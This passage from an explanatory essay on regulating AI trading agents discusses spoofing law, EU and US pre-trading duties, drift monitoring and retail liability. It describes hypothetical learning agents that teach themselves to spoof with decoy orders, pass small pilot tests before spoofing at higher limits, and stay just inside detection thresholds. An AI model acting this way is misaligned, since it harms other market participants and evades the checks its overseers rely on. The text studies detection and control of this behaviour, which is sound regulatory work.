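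Article 12 needn't produce this result. The bid gave a true signal while it was in the book, because someone was willing to buy 700 shares at $10.00 until the news came out. A law can therefore protect honest cancellations without considering the trader's motives, as long as it considers whether the order was genuine while it was open.

But that partly brings back the question of state of mind, which the reformers want to remove, because whether a person's order was genuine depends on whether they were willing to trade. Investigators can better test a program by rerunning it with its large bid hidden from other traders, a test that Byrd didn't report. An honest market maker would still have reason to post the bid, because it profits if someone sells to it, while a spoofer would not, because its decoy works only if other traders see it.

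In the Amazon example, hiding the large bid would make it worth no more than a small one. A regulator could require firms to show that their agents' large orders would be worth posting even if nobody could see them. Honest orders can also gain from being visible, so the test would have to allow for some gain. The test also requires a realistic simulator, and the firm must keep old versions of the agent's policy.

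A conduct rule could also rely on patterns over many orders. At Coscia's trial, an exchange's compliance director testified that traders normally place orders of roughly the same size and cancel them at the same rate. On the Intercontinental Exchange, about 52% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.5% of his large ones. A market maker that withdraws all its orders after bad news wouldn't normally produce such a gap.

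A learning agent might not produce it either. In the Amazon example, the large bid is almost as likely as the later sale to be at least partly filled, so counting orders with any fill would show almost no difference between them. Counting shares would reveal the difference, because nearly all of the large bid goes unfilled. The details of a conduct-based definition therefore matter a great deal, and a learning agent could discover how to stay just within the limits it sets.

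The existing intent test doesn't by itself protect every honest trader. The FIA described traders who enter larger orders than they need, to make sure they fill their hedging requirements, and then cancel the rest. These traders may well intend from the start to cancel part of the order. The CFTC protects them by treating a cancellation as lawful if it was part of a good-faith attempt to trade, which requires judging the circumstances as much as the intention.

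### Why fines may not be enough

*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* argues that holding firms liable under the Market Abuse Regulation can fail to deter manipulation by AI, leaving the rest of the market to bear the cost.

Suppose a regulator takes back all the profit from spoofing and adds a fine of three times that profit. A firm that is caught then pays four times what it gained, so spoofing is still profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below 25%. The chance of catching self-taught spoofing could easily be lower than that, because it is hard to detect.

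The fine also goes to the firm, usually years later, and never appears in the agent's reward. An agent trained on recent profit will keep spoofing until somebody changes its training or stops it. A fine can only work indirectly, by persuading managers to pay for better testing, and a firm that doesn't know its agent might spoof has little reason to respond to the threat. This is a strong reason to tell firms what to check in advance, as both the EU and the US already do to some extent.

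### European duties before trading

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that use algorithms to have effective controls. Among other things, the controls must prevent anyone from using the trading systems for a purpose contrary to the Market Abuse Regulation. A 2017 regulation known as RTS 6 supplies the details, and the UK has its own version. A firm must:

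- test an algorithm before using it, to check that it does not behave in an unintended way or contribute to disorderly trading;
- limit its orders and positions when it first goes live;
- monitor its trading for signs of manipulation;
- have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders;
- assess and validate its systems, algorithms and controls every year.

The requirement to test for unintended behaviour depends on what the firm intended. If the only description of the agent is "maximises profit", an agent that spoofs still fits that description. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms and found that many kept an inventory describing each algorithm's objective and intended behaviour. A more specific description, such as "quotes on both sides and cancels when its price forecast changes", gives testers something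 to compare with the agent's actual behaviour.

The same review found that, during testing, some firms focused on whether an algorithm worked properly and considered misconduct more thoroughly only in surveillance after trading. At such a firm, the first evidence of learned spoofing would come from a live market. The review also found that some compliance teams lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the algorithms' behaviour, and that firms using purchased algorithms relied on the sellers' simulations. These buyers may not know whether the simulated traders could react to a decoy order.

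Two practices that the FCA found among the firms would be less useful against spoofing than they seem. Some firms tested algorithms on historical periods of market stress, but replayed data doesn't react to the algorithm's orders. Others began with small pilot trades, which are a sensible protection against software faults but can't shift the balance of a deep order book. An agent could pass the pilot and start spoofing once the firm raised its limits.

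The FCA didn't create new requirements as a result of the review. It gave each firm individual feedback and used attestations with two firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request. An attestation is a formal assurance that a firm will make the necessary improvements.

### When the agent changes after approval

Approval applies to the agent the firm tested. If the agent keeps learning, it may be trading on a different policy a month later. RTS 6 requires firms to review and retest algorithms after a material change, so whether this requirement applies depends on whether learning counts as a material change.

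ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance, and says that firms must approve and record every such change. It gives retraining a machine-learning component as one example of a change after which retesting would be good practice. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

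To act on ESMA's warning, a firm has to keep the approved policy and measure changes from it. Suppose that on the day of approval the agent posts a large bid in 1% of its decisions, and that the figure rises by 0.1 percentage points each trading day, reaching 21% after 200 days. If the firm investigates any change of more than one percentage point, comparing the policy with the previous day's will never trigger an investigation, but comparing it with the approved version will trigger one on the eleventh day.

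An agent that updates after every trade fits this system badly, because no firm can retest it thousands of times a day. The simplest solution is to stop the agent from learning while it trades. The firm can retrain it separately on the new data and test the result as a new version. The agent adapts somewhat more slowly this way, and the safeguard isn't complete, because even a fixed policy may behave differently in market conditions that the tests didn't include.

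The briefing's guidance on testing is so general that a firm could retrain an agent, test it on replayed data and record a pass without learning whether the agent spoofs. ESMA (2026) described the briefing as non-binding when announcing it. National regulators can still use it in inspections, so a firm that ignored it would have more to explain.

According to ESMA, an investment firm that buys an algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with the rules, and must be able to suspend the algorithm without the seller's consent. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a market is also responsible for ensuring that they comply. The EU therefore already uses intermediaries as gatekeepers, much as Barr and colleagues recommend.

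The EU's AI Act adds little. An RL trading agent probably meets the Act's definition of an AI system, and ESMA notes that trading systems that meet it must comply with the Act. But the Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and its list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, includes only two from private finance: assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Trading isn't on the list. Even if it were, an agent's continued learning might not trigger a new assessment if the provider had described the limits of that learning beforehand, because the Act exempts some changes planned in advance.

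### US duties before trading

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. These brokers must have automated controls that block orders that exceed credit limits or appear to be errors, and must give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. They must also review the controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them.

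These controls check each order, so they work even if the agent has changed since approval. But every order in a spoof can pass them, because a decoy can be within the firm's credit limit and at a sensible price.

Brokers have other weaknesses as gatekeepers. A customer can split a spoof between two brokers, and brokers earn money from active customers. The largest trading firms are often brokers themselves, so they act as their own gatekeepers.

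Since 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has required people at its member firms who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm to pass an exam and register as securities traders. As Cartea and colleagues note, this makes them subject to SEC and FINRA rules on trading. Registration gives investigators a named person to question, and it should mean that developers know what spoofing is. But it doesn't reveal when the agent changes. If the agent's policy changes through learning alone, no one has modified it in the ordinary sense, and the registered developer may not have expected the change.

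The duties differ in how well they would cope with an agent that learned to spoof only after approval.

| Duty | When it applies | Would it catch the change? |
|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 testing | Before use and after a material change | Only if the firm treats learning as a change and tests in a market that reacts |
| RTS 6 annual validation | Once a year | Perhaps, but up to a year late |
| RTS 6 surveillance | Continuously | Yes, if the system recognises the pattern |
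| RTS 6 kill function | When somebody decides to use it | No, but it can stop the agent |
| Market Access Rule | Before each order, with an annual review | Only if an individual order breaks a limit |
| FINRA registration | When a person designs or significantly modifies an algorithm | No |

US futures markets have the least detailed requirements. In 2015 the CFTC proposed rules that would have made many automated traders test and monitor their algorithms. In 2020 it withdrew the proposal and instead adopted broad principles that require exchanges to prevent and manage disruptions caused by electronic trading. A proprietary firm could therefore train its agent for profit and trade futures without any federal duty as specific as those in RTS 6. The exchange's own rules would apply, but the spoofing ban would apply only if somebody had the required intent.

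### Recent policy, and agents that customers bring

Most regulators have relied on existing rules. In March 2025 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published a consultation report on AI in capital markets that described uses and risks without recommending new rules. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive technology. The proposal dealt with how firms treat customers and would not have addressed spoofing directly, but it was the agency's most ambitious attempt to regulate such systems. Since then, neither the SEC nor the CFTC appears to have adopted a rule on manipulation that an algorithm teaches itself.

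The arrival of retail trading agents has put some pressure on the SEC. Finder reports that members of Congress wrote to the agency in June 2026, urging it to return to the ideas in the 2023 proposal.

Liability is even harder to assign when retail customers use trading agents. Suppose a customer connects an AI agent to a brokerage account and tells it to make money, and the agent begins to spoof a thinly traded share. The customer doesn't know what spoofing is, the developer has never seen the account, and the broker doesn't supervise the agent. Under Robinhood's disclosures, customers assume all the risk of an agent's trades. Those terms can settle whether the broker or the customer bears a loss, but a private contract can't release a broker from its duties under the Market Access Rule or determine who manipulated the market.

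It may be that none of the three had the state of mind that the spoofing ban or section 10(b) requires. Under Article 12, a regulator could pursue the customer, who is responsible for the account but least able to prevent the problem. Of the three, only the broker routinely sees the orders, so requiring brokers to monitor agents' sequences of orders would probably do more good than a larger fine for the customer.
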